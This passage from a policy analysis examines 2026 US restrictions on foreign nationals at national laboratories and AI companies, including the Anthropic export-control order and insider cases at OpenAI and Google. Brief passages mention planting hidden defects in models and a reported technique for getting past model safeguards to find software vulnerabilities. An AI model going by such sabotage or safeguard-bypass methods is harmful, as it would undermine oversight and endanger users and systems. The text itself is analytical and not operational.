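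These partnerships put more valuable secrets within reach of the same people. A spy with access to a shared computing system might find a company's unreleased model weights as well as information related to nuclear work. CSIS was mainly concerned about hackers. It recommended cyber defenses and strict identity checks for shared data, but did not propose limits by nationality.

The access rules also affect the companies' own researchers. A Chinese citizen at OpenAI could not go to Los Alamos to fix the company's model without a waiver that an official had certified to Congress. A Canadian colleague would need the ordinary approval, and also an LAA if the work was classified.

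On January 13, 2026, Cotton, Lee and nine other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from every national laboratory site, and from the laboratories' information and technology. They argued that vetting could not solve the problem, for three reasons:

- more Chinese nationals were arriving than the counterintelligence office could vet;
- China hid their ties to the Communist Party;
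- the government could force even an unaffiliated scientist to reveal what she had learned.

The department could address the shortage of vetters by hiring more of them or admitting fewer people. Hidden ties and coercion are harder to address. But the senators overstated the risk of coercion when they wrote that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over" to the party. The government can compel people, but that does not mean it compels all of them, and the letter cited no theft from the Genesis Mission.

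The Washington Times (2026) discussed the letter alongside Chinese espionage in the 1990s. According to the newspaper, the CIA found that this espionage had obtained U.S. secrets about every deployed nuclear warhead. That history is a strong reason to protect the weapons laboratories, which the 2025 ban already covers, but it is less useful for deciding policy at a civilian laboratory that holds no weapons designs.

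Cotton's position on permanent residents also seems to have hardened. At the hearing he said he was not talking about naturalized citizens or "even a legal permanent resident". The January letter warned that permanent residents could add hundreds or thousands to the 3,200, and its proposed ban on "Chinese nationals" made no exception for them.

### What changed in 2026

In its March order, issued eleven weeks after the letter, Wright's department kept the case-by-case system for the civilian laboratories rather than adopting the complete ban. The order also wrote the existing ban at the weapons sites into the department's procedures and required more information about applicants. People who already had access did not need a new review until their next renewal, so the new requirements will take up to four years to reach everyone. A separate order in February added counterintelligence requirements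 to contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026).

In June, Cotton and Lee wrote to Wright again, complaining that the department had not substantially reduced the laboratories' exposure. They cited fiscal 2025 data, which cover the year to September 2025. About half of that year was before the weapons-site ban took effect and all of it was before the March order, so the figures don't reflect any effect of the March order.

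Congress could still impose a complete ban. Senators Cotton and Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025, and Lee's office blames Democrats on the Senate Energy Committee for blocking it (*Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). Congressman Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a House version in August 2026. His office says it would restrict nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba (*Congressman Pat Harrigan Introduces GATE Act to Protect U.S. National Laboratories*, 2026). AIP's bill tracker lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction (*Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026*, 2026).

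Under the House bill, only the Energy Secretary could admit someone from the five countries, in consultation with the department's intelligence chief, and only if the benefits outweighed the risks to national security and the economy. The department would have to notify Congress within 30 days. These details come from *СМИ* (2026), in which the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti summarizes a Washington Free Beacon report.

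Another bill would bar intelligence agencies from funding research at any national laboratory that admits people from countries of risk, with a narrow waiver, according to *Congresswoman Tenney Introduces No Hostile ONLOOKERS Act*, from her office. A civilian laboratory with intelligence contracts might then have to choose between those contracts and all its Chinese researchers, including any who work on unrelated open science.

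### The reported limits at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, houses the government's AI testing center. In February 2026 it appeared to be limiting foreign researchers from every country. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported unpublished rules that capped international graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at three years and required senior officials to review their access agreements. Sources inside NIST said the changes could force out hundreds of scientists, some of them in the middle of experiments.

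Doctoral students had the most to lose, because a PhD often takes five years or more. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* reported that researchers at NIST estimated that several hundred people working at its two campuses were not US citizens. Boulder Reporting Lab reported that NIST's press office defended the policy as a way to safeguard American science but did not address its effects on the researchers. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) told NIST to stop until Congress could consider whether the changes were necessary.

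On March 6 NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, sent researchers their first written message about the matter. He wrote that there was no explicit ban on associates from any country and no mandated limit on their stay, according to Boulder Reporting Lab, which called this an apparent retreat. Foreign students choosing doctoral programs in February would have had to decide without knowing whether NIST would let them finish. There seems to be no public count of how many researchers left or turned down places before his message, and it is unclear whether the cap ever affected the AI testing center.

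## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's models

The Energy Department can decide who enters its laboratories because it owns them. Anthropic is a private company, but in March 2026 the Pentagon cited the company's Chinese employees in court as a reason to distrust it. In June the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign researchers, to use the company's two newest models.

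### The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic's workforce

The court case grew out of a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its most sensitive computer systems. Anthropic sued on March 9.

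Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo behind the designation. He told the court in a declaration that Anthropic employed "a large number of foreign nationals to build and support its LLM products". He wrote that many were from China and would pose a greater risk if they complied with China's National Intelligence Law. JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks* reports that he accepted that other major labs working with the Pentagon might have similar risks, but thought their security practices and record of trustworthy behavior reduced them. He considered Anthropic different because of its leaders' attitude to the military.

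This argument has little to do with the workforce. If a rival lab employs as many Chinese nationals, the Chinese government can put the same pressure on them. A company's dispute with the Pentagon does not make it easier to threaten its engineers' parents. Michael's comparison would make sense if Anthropic guarded its models less carefully than its rivals, but the passages JBizNews quotes contain no evidence of that.

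Before the dispute, the Pentagon's own security agency, DCSA, vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). DCSA evidently did not think the company's workforce disqualified it. The clearance does not prove that every foreign employee was harmless, however, since a cleared company may still employ foreign nationals on other work.

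Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, answered Michael in his own declaration. He wrote that Anthropic personnel went through the government's security clearance vetting. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff had built the models meant for classified systems, according to AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals*.

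His answer addresses only part of the concern. Foreign nationals can't hold clearances, so the vetted employees he described cannot have been the Chinese researchers Michael was worried about. Those researchers may still have worked on the general models and training methods that Anthropic builds on to develop its government versions. A saboteur among them would have to plant a flaw early and hope it survived later training.

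A foreign employee at Anthropic might, in theory, help build a model with a hidden defect, but the defect would also have to get through the Pentagon's tests. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and Anthropic can't see the military's prompts or alter a model once it is installed. The government did not dispute those facts in court. The employee therefore could not read the prompts or switch Claude off during an operation.

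### What the courts did with it

The California court temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Its 59-page order examines Michael's memo and both of his declarations in detail but does not discuss the foreign staff. By August, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The court found that the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government still relied on was a lack of "trust", and that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

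The disappearance of the workforce argument is odd, because it fitted the law better than most of the government's case. Congress wrote the supply chain statute to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it listed foreign intelligence among the threats. The court held that a company openly insisting on a contract term does not fit that description, but an engineer secretly working for Chinese intelligence would.

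But two weaknesses in the argument may explain why the government did not press it. The argument also applied to Anthropic's competitors, as Michael had conceded. And the statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures than exclusion, but the court found no sign that he had. If Chinese employees were the problem, the Pentagon could have asked Anthropic to keep them away from the military's models.

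Michael's position makes his account harder to rely on. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat in his memo, he told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The court took the email as further evidence that national security was a pretext.

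Anthropic lost a parallel case in Washington over a designation under a different law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the federal appeals court there rejected the company's challenge on September 25, holding that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. The Clearinghouse's summary does not mention the foreign workforce. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

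### The ban that officials considered before June

The White House was meanwhile preparing an executive order on advanced AI. Administration officials suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether, according to Just Security's summary of a report by the technology news site The Information. The industry objected, and President Trump's June 2 order did not include the proposal.

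The June 2 order set up a voluntary arrangement instead. Developers could show the government certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Three days later, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, offered AI companies help with personnel vetting.

No public record seems to show which labs objected, what they offered in return or whether officials promised them anything about their foreign staff. But The Information's report suggests the labs could protect those employees by lobbying together while the government was drafting a general policy. Anthropic had no such opportunity ten days later, when the Commerce Department imposed a similar restriction on it alone.

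### From June 12 to June 30

The department used an is-informed letter. BIS usually controls a technology by adding it to a published control list. With an is-informed letter, it tells a single company that particular exports now need a licence because they might reach a dangerous user, even if the list does not require one. HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about products for China.

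A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before Anthropic could release its Mythos or Fable models to any destination or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter explicitly covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreign persons inside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

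Anthropic had made Fable 5 generally available only days earlier. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a much smaller group. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign persons, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Even a customer with perfect records of its employees would have struggled to comply. Suppose a bank in New York had built Fable 5 into its programmers' code-checking tool. An Indian programmer on a work visa might send requests to the model without logging in to an Anthropic product or knowing which model the tool used. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for such indirect connections, including those used by contractors and automated software agents.

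On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second that removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign national employees, and "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organizations included major American companies and government agencies (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The second letter changed nothing for Fable 5.

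Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began turning the models back on. The table shows whether the letters required a licence at each stage. Anthropic's shutdown was broader than the controls because it also cut off American customers.

| Who wanted access | June 12 to 26 | June 26 to 30 | After June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign-person staff, Mythos 5 | Licence required | No licence | No licence |
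| Anthropic's foreign-person staff, Fable 5 | Licence required | Licence required | No licence |
| Foreign staff of approved organizations, Mythos 5 | Licence required | No licence | No licence |
| Other foreign persons, either model | Licence required | Licence required | No licence |
| Citizens and permanent residents in the United States, either model | No licence | No licence | No licence |

Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences for its foreign researchers, but at BIS's average processing speed in 2025, the first licence would have arrived about six weeks after the government stopped requiring them.

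### What the foreign staff could not do

Just Security states that Anthropic's customers and its foreign-person employees both lost access to the models. Neither the company nor its employees seem to have said publicly what work stopped or whether American staff kept using the models internally, so the likely effects have to be inferred from the terms of the letters.

The order's clearest effect was on safeguard work. The government's complaint was that people could get around Fable 5's protections, but one of the employees best placed to fix them might have been a foreign national. A British safety researcher on a work visa, for example, could not have tried the reported trick on Fable 5 or tested a repair without a licence. From June 26 she could have used Mythos 5, the less protected version, but still not Fable 5. Allowing access to Mythos 5 first makes some sense for the approved organizations,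 which wanted it to defend their own systems, but much less for a researcher trying to fix Fable 5's protections.

The letter restricted the release of a model, and it is unclear whether that covered a colleague's description of a test result or a chart from an old training run. A cautious lawyer would probably have kept foreign staff away from both until BIS clarified the restriction. Foreign researchers could still have worked on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and read anything Anthropic had published.

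Anthropic would also have needed a list of the foreign persons on its staff. It presumably knew whose visas it had sponsored. But the Justice Department discourages export checks on staff who don't handle controlled items, and before 5:21 that Friday the company had little reason to think its models were controlled.

### Permanent residents

The June 12 letter applied to foreign persons, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as covering "any foreign national", including those who work for the company. The difference matters to permanent residents, who are foreign nationals in the everyday sense but not foreign persons under the EAR.

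A Chinese citizen with a green card who trains models at Anthropic would have needed no licence under the letter's wording, and could have kept using Mythos 5 on the evening of June 12. A manager who had read only the company's statement might well have locked that employee out. There is no public evidence that this happened, but if it did, Anthropic repeated the mistake alleged against SpaceX.

The confusion extended beyond Anthropic. HSF Kramer wrote that the company could not restrict Fable 5 to "only US citizens", although the letter would have allowed permanent residents to use it too. BIS itself used "foreign nationals" in the title of its guidance on licences for employees before changing it to "foreign persons".

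The June 26 letter used the broader term, but this caused no difficulty because the letter exempted Anthropic's "foreign national employees". That group includes every foreign person on the staff, so the exemption covered all the employees whom the first letter restricted. Using the term in a future restriction would be more serious, because permanent residents would have to work out whether BIS meant to include them.

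### The reasons given by each side

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain in the letter why that risk required a worldwide restriction.

A warning from another American company seems to have triggered the order. Mayer Brown cites press reports that the company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. If so, users might be able to get the models to find previously unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them.

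Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique, which mainly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without the technique.

Outside testers, including the US and UK governments, had worked with Anthropic's teams for thousands of hours without finding a method that defeated its safeguards in general, but the company expected that someone eventually would. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

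Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the weakness, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical details that outsiders could use to check the company's account.

The government's two concerns also differ in how well they support a nationality limit. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to exclude foreign persons, since an American criminal could exploit it just as easily. It is an even poorer reason to exclude Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom would already have had access to the model without those safeguards for their work.

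The fear of foreign military intelligence is more closely tied to nationality. It could justify close attention to an employee with family in Beijing or a history of work for the Chinese military, but it does little to explain why a Canadian or a Dane needed a licence. The second letter exempted Anthropic's own staff while most foreign customers were still shut out, which suggests that Commerce, after evaluating the risk of diversion, did not regard the staff as the main problem.

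### The legal basis

Mayer Brown identifies two legal authorities in the June 12 letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the EAR, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

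It is unclear what item the June letter controlled. The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, and define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify that item. The definition includes the word "models", but BIS put it there in 1996 or earlier, so it almost certainly did not have systems like Claude in mind. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had covered model weights. The June letter went further and restricted the use of a model by people who never received its weights.

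That conflicts with BIS's earlier advice. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that giving someone remote access to software is not an export if the person receives no technology or source code. For example, a designer in Toronto who runs a drafting program on a server in Virginia receives drawings but not the program. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026.

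Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power. It is some evidence, but a pending bill does not settle what existing law means, and legislators sometimes propose bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The government could reply that AI differs from a drafting program. An essay from the Harvard Law Review treats as unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. An answer can contain new technical information, such as working instructions for an attack on a computer network, and that information might itself fall under the EAR. This would be a good argument for controlling dangerous answers, but it would not obviously justify requiring a licence for harmless requests, such as help with a cover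 letter.

Anthropic's foreign researchers may have been in a weaker legal position than its customers. The cloud opinions protect people who receive neither technology nor source code, but an engineer who develops a model will often read its source code and may be able to copy its weights. Showing source code to a foreign person in the United States is a conventional deemed export. If BIS had the power to control these models at all, it had a much stronger claim over researchers who read the training code than over the Toronto customer who types a question.

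The worldwide scope would be hard to defend in either case. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users connected with particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. BIS might argue that a spy could log in through a third country, but that argument works only for anonymous customers, not for an employee whose name, address and work history Anthropic already has.

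#### The process and the Legion lawsuit

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). BIS had consulted other agencies in 2022 before it exempted chip engineers from new controls. If it had done so in June, those agencies might have asked what would happen to Anthropic's foreign employees before the letter went out.

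Members of Congress questioned the order within a week. A June 18 letter to Lutnick from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), called the order a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable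 5* (2026).

The court does not seem to have issued a public ruling in the case. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to vacate. The court may therefore never decide whether the order was lawful, and BIS could use the same legal theory again.

### Other labs and later models

At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models that month to a small group of approved organizations. Neither HSF Kramer nor Mayer Brown mentions any limit on OpenAI's own foreign researchers, and there is no public sign that OpenAI had to negotiate over them. A staggered release delays customers' access, while a licence requirement like Anthropic's can also stop a lab's staff from working.

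The June 30 withdrawal applied only to Anthropic's two models. Just Security warned that the government could still take similar action against future models from any lab. According to Mayer Brown, BIS's action can be read narrowly, as a response to two models with unusual hacking abilities, or broadly, as a claim of power over AI models in general. Under the broad reading, foreign employees who build or maintain a lab's systems might need licences for their ordinary work. A lab planning next year's hiring can't tell which reading BIS would adopt.

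Anthropic seems to have prepared for another order. HSF Kramer noticed that the company's privacy policy now says it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. That data might let Anthropic cut off foreign users while keeping Americans connected. The company would also have to ask about green cards and asylum, because an Indian passport does not show whether its holder is a foreign person. Better screening would also make a future order cheaper for the company and less visible to the public, which might make officials more willing to issue one.

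Under the system used in June, a lab learns that its foreign researchers need licences only when the letter arrives. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. A lab could then check a planned model against the thresholds and apply for licences during training, much as a chip maker can check the list before hiring an engineer.

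## The OpenAI and Google insider cases

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, was arrested four months after the June order, and his arrest started a national argument about foreign staff at AI labs. He had a green card, so the order, which applied only to foreign persons, would not have covered him. He is fighting the charge, and no court has decided whether he is guilty.

The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, is further along. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computers. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions.

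### The recording device at OpenAI

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, Washington Post, 2026) reported that he had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. He was also a part-time partner at a venture capital fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology.

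The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, adds details from the FBI and OpenAI. The authorities allege this sequence:

- **September 24 to 30:** Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building and installing an audio recorder and encrypting the recordings. He also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met.
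- **About September 28:** He hid a recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room. He had no authority to take part in meetings there.
- **September 30:** An OpenAI team that sweeps rooms for bugs found the device. The company called the FBI.
- **October 5:** Security cameras filmed him looking behind the television, but the device was gone. At about the same time he left a bag unattended in another room, with his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder inside.
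- **October 9:** OpenAI fired him and the FBI arrested him.

Forlini called the October 5 visit a continued breakdown in security because OpenAI had known about the bug for five days. But the company was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI, and investigators may have wanted to see who came back for the device.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The charge carries a maximum sentence of five years and doesn't require proof that he stole a trade secret or worked for a foreign government. But in announcing the arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and FBI director Kash Patel called this work one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

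OpenAI said on October 13 that it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement came early and did not cover much of what a lab would want to protect. Someone listening to executives could learn which research had worked, what the company planned to release and what it had told the government.

Prosecutors have since told the court that they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Many of these involved possible trade secrets. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that at least one involved representatives of a foreign government and that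 Alfozan had sorted AI-generated transcripts by date and content. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports a further allegation that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

If prosecutors have the dates right, he had been recording for weeks before he installed the device that OpenAI found. The sweep team worked quickly, but it would have caught only the end of the operation.

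### Saudi contacts and the bail dispute

The alleged connection to Saudi Arabia rests mostly on messages and travel. Prosecutors say Alfozan often exchanged WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family in 2025 and 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*. The royal tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI project and told him the kingdom needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", apparently slang for complete agreement, but indicated he would stay at OpenAI until his shares vested. Their last known exchange was on October 5, the day he looked behind the television. Focal News reports that he was also in touch with the Saudi communications ministry.

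The messages are consistent with a man collecting secrets for his next employer, but they don't establish that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked him to. A job offer doesn't mean he was told to spy, and many engineers wait for their shares to vest before leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported that in October the FBI was examining whether he had gathered information to offer to the Saudi government without having been recruited. The FBI was also considering charges of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The interception charge appears to be the only one so far.

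Prosecutors also pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia that Alfozan had bought for himself, his wife and their baby son. The flight was due to leave three days after his arrest. His wife and son left without him, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. His lawyers replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, that no military money was involved and that Alfozan often booked one-way flights.

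The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay Alfozan's bail, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said this seemed like a blank check. On October 19 he ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

Tse changed his mind five weeks later. Alfozan's lawyers argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation wasn't finished. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said on November 24, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to pay half the bond, and three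 old friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

The judge was deciding whether to keep Alfozan in jail, so the remark describes the evidence prosecutors had at that point and doesn't clear him of spying. The next day, the government asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, and the court scheduled a hearing for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

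### Linwei Ding at Google

Alfozan allegedly bugged a room whose meetings he had no right to attend. Ding took documents from the network he worked on every day.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports trial evidence that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. These secrets concerned the machines that train large models, and the jury's findings did not include theft of a model's weights.

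Around June 2022 he was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

The 2024 indictment alleges that he got past Google's controls by pasting material from its files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. It also alleges that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. By its account, Google noticed him uploading some other files in early December 2023, but he signed a statement that he had deleted any company material. The company found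 the older uploads, the first of which was by then about 19 months old, only after it learned at the end of the month that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing.

Google could have closed most of these gaps without knowing Ding's nationality. Comparing badge records with laptop locations, or searching all his past uploads after detecting one, would have given Google a good chance of catching him earlier.

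On August 20, 2026, the judge acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts and upheld his convictions on the seven counts of trade secret theft. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The jury had heard that Ding applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, promised to help China reach an international level of computing power, and intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. A founder looking for money might well write such statements to please officials, so they are hard to use as proof of what Ding intended when he took the files.

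Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, on the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and on three related entities, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports.

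### How nationality rules would have treated the two men

When agents arrested Ding in 2024, the US Department of Justice described him as a Chinese national living in Newark, California. That description fits someone with either a work visa or a green card, and two of the four rules below would have applied to him differently depending on which he held.

| Rule | Alfozan | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export licensing | No licence needed | No licence needed with a green card; on a visa, it depends on the technology |
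| An order like the one against Anthropic, covering foreign persons | Not covered | Covered only if he had no green card |
| A ban like the weapons laboratories', covering citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Not covered | Covered |
| Citizens only, as for a security clearance | Excluded | Excluded |

Only the citizenship rule would have excluded both men, and its effect would depend on what they were excluded from. Google could have kept Ding away from the chip designs by restricting those files to citizens. The same restriction on OpenAI's executive meetings would have made no difference, because Alfozan already wasn't allowed in them. To stop him, OpenAI would have had to keep him out of the building, which in practice means not hiring him. Some people have called for labs to employ only citizens, but discrimination law forbids most private employers from doing that on their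 own initiative.

Even if Ding had a work visa, the deemed export rule might not have stopped him. BIS exempted employees from the chip controls it added in October 2022, about halfway through his uploads. Older controls may have covered some of the material, but Google could have applied for a licence, and BIS rarely refused one. The official reviewing his resume would have found little if the review happened before he began talking to the Chinese start-up.

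There was more for contact-based vetting to find in Alfozan's case. A question about outside business interests should have revealed the investment fund, and a duty to report contacts with foreign officials would have covered the royal. But many honest Saudi engineers have business at home or know someone in government. A lab would have to decide what to do about all of them, and an employee who meant to steal could choose not to report the contact.

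An older Saudi case also involved an American. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* concerns allegations that insiders gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. Of the two former employees, Ali Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen and Ahmad Abouammo was a US citizen. A citizenship rule at Twitter would have denied access to Alzabarah but not to Abouammo.

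### Espionage by birthplace and citizenship

Three cases can't establish how often foreign nationals spy compared with citizens. The broadest count comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors more immigration. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, identified 1,485 people who had spied or committed related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019:

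| Birthplace | People identified | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 890 | About 1 in 2.2 million |
| United States | 583 | About 1 in 13.1 million |
| Unknown | 12 | Not given |

By this estimate, foreign-born people were about six times as likely as native-born Americans to commit such a crime and be found out. Cato has a political interest in playing down the danger from immigrants, so its finding of a higher rate deserves some weight. Still, native-born Americans made up nearly two-fifths of the total.

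The figures have several limitations when applied to an AI lab. They classify people by birthplace, so they count naturalized citizens as foreign-born, although a citizenship rule would let those people in. Most of the victims were government bodies, and companies were the victims in only about 16% of cases. The count also leaves out everyone who was never caught. Investigators who watch Chinese-born scientists more closely will catch more of them, which raises the measured rate. But a foreign spy who goes home before anyone notices may never be counted. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

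*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examines 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. It is the fourth report in a series from the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Most of the 209 were born in the United States, although naturalized citizens and people with foreign ties made up a larger share after 1990. Two of the most damaging, Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI, were native-born and had passed the government's most thorough vetting.

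PERSEREC deliberately left foreign nationals out of its espionage series, so the series can't be used to compare them with citizens. It does give an idea of the espionage that still occurs after a citizenship rule and a background investigation. Many of the 209 people in the series held clearances, and the government had excluded nearly all foreign nationals from the secrets these people sold.

#### A worked example

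Suppose the frontier labs together employ 6,000 citizens and 3,000 foreign nationals in sensitive jobs. Suppose that over the next ten years, 1 in 6,000 of the citizens and 1 in 1,000 of the foreign nationals would steal secrets for another country. These rates are invented. They keep Cato's six-to-one ratio but are much higher than its figures for the general population, because an AI lab is a far more attractive target than an ordinary workplace.

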